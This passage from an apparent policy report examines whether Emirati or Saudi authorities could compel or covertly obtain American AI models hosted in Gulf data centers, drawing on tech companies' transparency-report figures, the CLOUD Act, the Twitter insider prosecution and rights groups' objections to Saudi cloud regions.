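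Canada's trade minister confirmed that officials from Canada, RIM's home country, were also talking to the company and to the Saudis. The US government would have a much larger stake in a dispute over an American model, because it also controls the supply of chips. That should make a Gulf government more cautious than it was with RIM, but it also makes a quiet settlement between governments more likely, and the developer might have little say in it.

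### The requests that companies report

Large technology companies publish transparency reports on how many government requests for customer data they receive and how often they provide data in response. Apple gives figures for all three countries for July to December 2025.

| Type of request | UAE | Saudi Arabia | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data from customers' accounts | 1 request for 1 account; none granted | 0 | 16,809 requests for 52,948 accounts; 91% granted |
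| Details linked to a device | 4; none granted | 1; not granted | 5,745; 84% granted |
| Details linked to a payment or gift card | 37; none granted | 0 | 1,220; 73% granted |
| Emergencies | 1; not granted | 0 | 1,143; 75% granted |

"Granted" means Apple provided at least some data. The UAE made 43 requests in all and received no data. Singapore, with far fewer people, made 337 and received data in 212 cases, so population alone does not explain the low Emirati number.

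These are mostly ordinary police inquiries about lost phones, fraud and suspects' accounts. American intelligence orders are separate, and Apple is allowed to report them only in broad ranges. It received between 500 and 999 orders for content under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, covering at least 77,500 accounts.

The headline figures from other companies concern worldwide or American requests. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* counts 374,516 requests worldwide in the first half of 2025, including 81,064 from the United States. More than three-quarters of the American requests came with an order not to tell the user. Microsoft's *Government Requests for Customer Data Report* counts 27,412 requests for data from consumer services in the second half of 2025, including 5,587 from American law enforcement. Of the American requests, 115 were warrants for content stored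 outside the United States.

#### Business customers

The figures for business customers, which are more relevant to an AI developer, are far smaller. Microsoft received 190 law enforcement requests worldwide for business customers' data in the same half-year. It had to disclose content in 45 cases, 31 of them to American authorities. Three of those 31 involved foreign customers whose data was stored outside the United States. One of the three was in Europe, and Microsoft does not give the location of the other two.

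AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* states that the company has not given the US government any business or government customer's content stored outside the United States since it began reporting the figure in 2020. Google's *Enterprise Cloud requests for customer information* says that Google counts requests about business customers separately and advises governments to approach the customer first.

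These numbers partly support American companies that play down the CLOUD Act. US prosecutors can demand a foreign business's files from a server abroad, but they have rarely obtained them from Microsoft or AWS. The numbers don't show what would happen if an American agency badly wanted a Saudi company's model. The law allows the agency to demand it, and Microsoft's three disclosures in six months show that the company will comply when it has to.

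Microsoft also reports that none of the disclosures included content that a business, public body or school stored on Azure, its main cloud computing service. A developer renting Microsoft's machines would normally keep its model there, so no police force in any country obtained a business customer's model from Azure through a reported request in those six months. This does not rule out a police raid, pressure on an employee or a disclosure that Microsoft had to keep secret. The period also predates most of the Gulf capacity meant for American models.

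#### Why so few requests come from the Gulf

Transparency reports can't show why Gulf authorities ask American companies for little. The authorities may rarely need to ask, or they may be exercising restraint, but there are also other explanations.

One explanation is that much of the data was stored outside the two countries. Microsoft had not yet opened its Saudi data center region in 2025. Foreign police who want the content of an Apple account usually have to go through the US government, so Emirati and Saudi investigators have little reason to ask Apple directly. This explanation is weaker for the UAE, where Microsoft has run data centers since 2019.

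The authorities also have easier ways to get information than compelling a data center operator. Police can seize a suspect's phone or ask a state-controlled phone company for data. Saudi Arabia also has an app, Kollona Amn, through which citizens can report one another's posts. In 2022 a Saudi court sentenced Salma al-Shehab, a doctoral student in Britain, to 34 years in prison for her activity on Twitter. Someone had reported her tweets through the app, according to a Guardian report that Human Rights Watch cites. Prosecutors already had her public posts, so they did not need Twitter's records to build a case. Courts later cut the sentence, and she left prison in 2025.

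Secrecy could also reduce the numbers. Microsoft's totals include requests that it must keep secret from customers, as well as other countries' national security demands, but it can publish only what the law allows. Britain, for example, makes Apple wait six months and report some of its warrants in bands of 500. Emirati and Saudi confidentiality rules are broad enough that a local subsidiary might decide not to report an order even to its American headquarters. Outsiders couldn't detect the omission from the published figures.

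Reports by American companies also leave out demands made to others. If an official asked the local owner of a data center for a drive, the request would not appear in the cloud company's figures unless the owner told the company.

Some government demands are meant to restrict what people can see rather than to obtain data. In May, the Gulf Centre for Human Rights (2026) accused Meta of blocking critics' Facebook accounts in Saudi Arabia at the government's request. The accounts belonged to two rights organizations, a researcher and an activist, and the groups reported similar restrictions in the UAE. This shows that Gulf governments make demands of large American companies and sometimes get what they ask for, though not that Meta would hand over private messages, let alone a model. For an AI developer, an order to change what a chatbot tells people in Saudi Arabia may be more likely than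 an order to hand over the model.

### The objections to Saudi cloud regions

Rights groups have asked cloud companies to explain in advance how they would respond to Saudi demands. In December 2020 Google agreed with Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, to open a cloud region mainly for businesses in the kingdom. The following May, 32 organizations and seven individuals urged Google to halt the plan, in a statement that Human Rights Watch published. They wanted Google to publish a summary of its human rights assessment and to identify the government requests it would refuse.

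Google replied that an independent assessor had examined the region and that the company had acted on the issues identified. According to Access Now, Google did not say what it had done or whether the assessor had consulted people who might be affected. The groups also said that Google's reporting on government requests covers those made through formal channels. Google opened the Dammam region in November 2023.

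Microsoft kept its answers to Human Rights Watch off the record but gave a short public reply to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. In it, Microsoft (2023) described the planned Saudi region as consistent with its "commitment to protecting fundamental rights" and mentioned its policy for data centers in countries with human rights problems, but did not identify any Saudi request that it would refuse. Microsoft went ahead with construction, as did AWS after similar objections.

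The groups wrote before these regions opened, so their statements are warnings about what Saudi authorities might do with the data, not evidence of what they have done. Nor are the companies' general replies evidence that the data is safe. Companies may say so little because a published list of refusals could anger the government or help officials phrase their requests. A developer negotiating a large contract can ask for that information under a confidentiality agreement.

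### Going round legal process

The strongest evidence that a Gulf state has bypassed formal requests to an American technology company comes from a US prosecution. In 2019, US prosecutors charged two Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships, and Ali Alzabarah, an engineer. They accused Alzabarah of looking up more than 6,000 accounts in 2015. Saudi police had also sent Twitter emergency requests about the users of at least 33 of those accounts. By the prosecutors' account, Saudi officials were using an insider while also making requests through the official channel.

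In 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an unregistered agent of Saudi Arabia, among other crimes. Alzabarah, another former employee, had left for Saudi Arabia before American police could arrest him. Human Rights Watch said the two employees' access had helped the Saudi authorities unmask anonymous critics. It also described the case of Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, an anonymous critic on Twitter whom the authorities identified and arrested in 2018. A court sentenced him to 20 years in prison in April 2021. Human Rights Watch did not directly attribute his arrest to the two employees.

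The Twitter case shows why a low number of official requests is poor evidence of restraint. It is less comparable to the theft of a model, because Alzabarah could look up one user at a time and each record was small. Someone copying a large model would have to move far more data out of a system that should be monitored for such transfers. An administrator who also controlled the monitoring would have a better chance of succeeding.

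Human Rights Watch also cites spyware attacks on Saudi dissidents, a New York Times journalist and an Amnesty International staff member. Spyware on an administrator's phone could reveal passwords or give officials information to use against that person, even if the data center was secure.

Saudi Arabia has also used detention to obtain property. In 2017 the authorities arrested prominent businessmen, royals and officials and pressed them to hand over assets in return for release, "outside of any recognizable legal process," according to Human Rights Watch. That year they also arrested a Saudi partner at the consulting firm McKinsey. The government presented the wider arrests as an anti-corruption campaign. The arrests don't show that it would treat an American cloud company's executives the same way, and most of the people detained were Saudis. But an operator's plan for resisting an order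 should not assume that the state will always go through its courts, especially if the plan depends on a Saudi manager refusing in person.

### What is known about demands for models

None of these disputes, company figures or court cases involves an Emirati or Saudi demand for model weights, or for access to an AI system through the company that hosts it. This is only weak evidence that neither government has made such a demand.

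Companies designed their transparency reports to count government requests for user data. OpenAI reported that from July to December 2025 it received 224 requests for records such as account details, 75 for content and 10 in emergencies, and that it disclosed data in response to 209 of the 309. A demand for the model itself would not fit any of these categories, and neither would an order to run the model for a ministry, which involves no disclosure of data.

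There has also been little time for a case to arise. Developers have only recently begun to place large amounts of computing capacity in the Gulf, and the host states are still trying to attract more developers.

A successful demand might not be public, since the operator may have had to keep quiet and the developer may not have noticed the copying. Suppose an observer initially thought there was a 20% chance that one of the governments had made such a demand, and that only one demand in ten would become public. Hearing of no case should lower that estimate only to about 18%.

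Better reporting would make a lack of reported demands more informative. Cloud companies could publish the number of demands for customers' software and models in each country, even when that number is zero. A developer could also require the operator's American headquarters to confirm every week that it knows of no demand for the model. If a confirmation didn't arrive, the developer would withdraw the decryption key. Emirati or Saudi prosecutors might treat deliberately missing a confirmation as disclosing the demand. The method would fail if local staff obeyed an order without telling headquarters.
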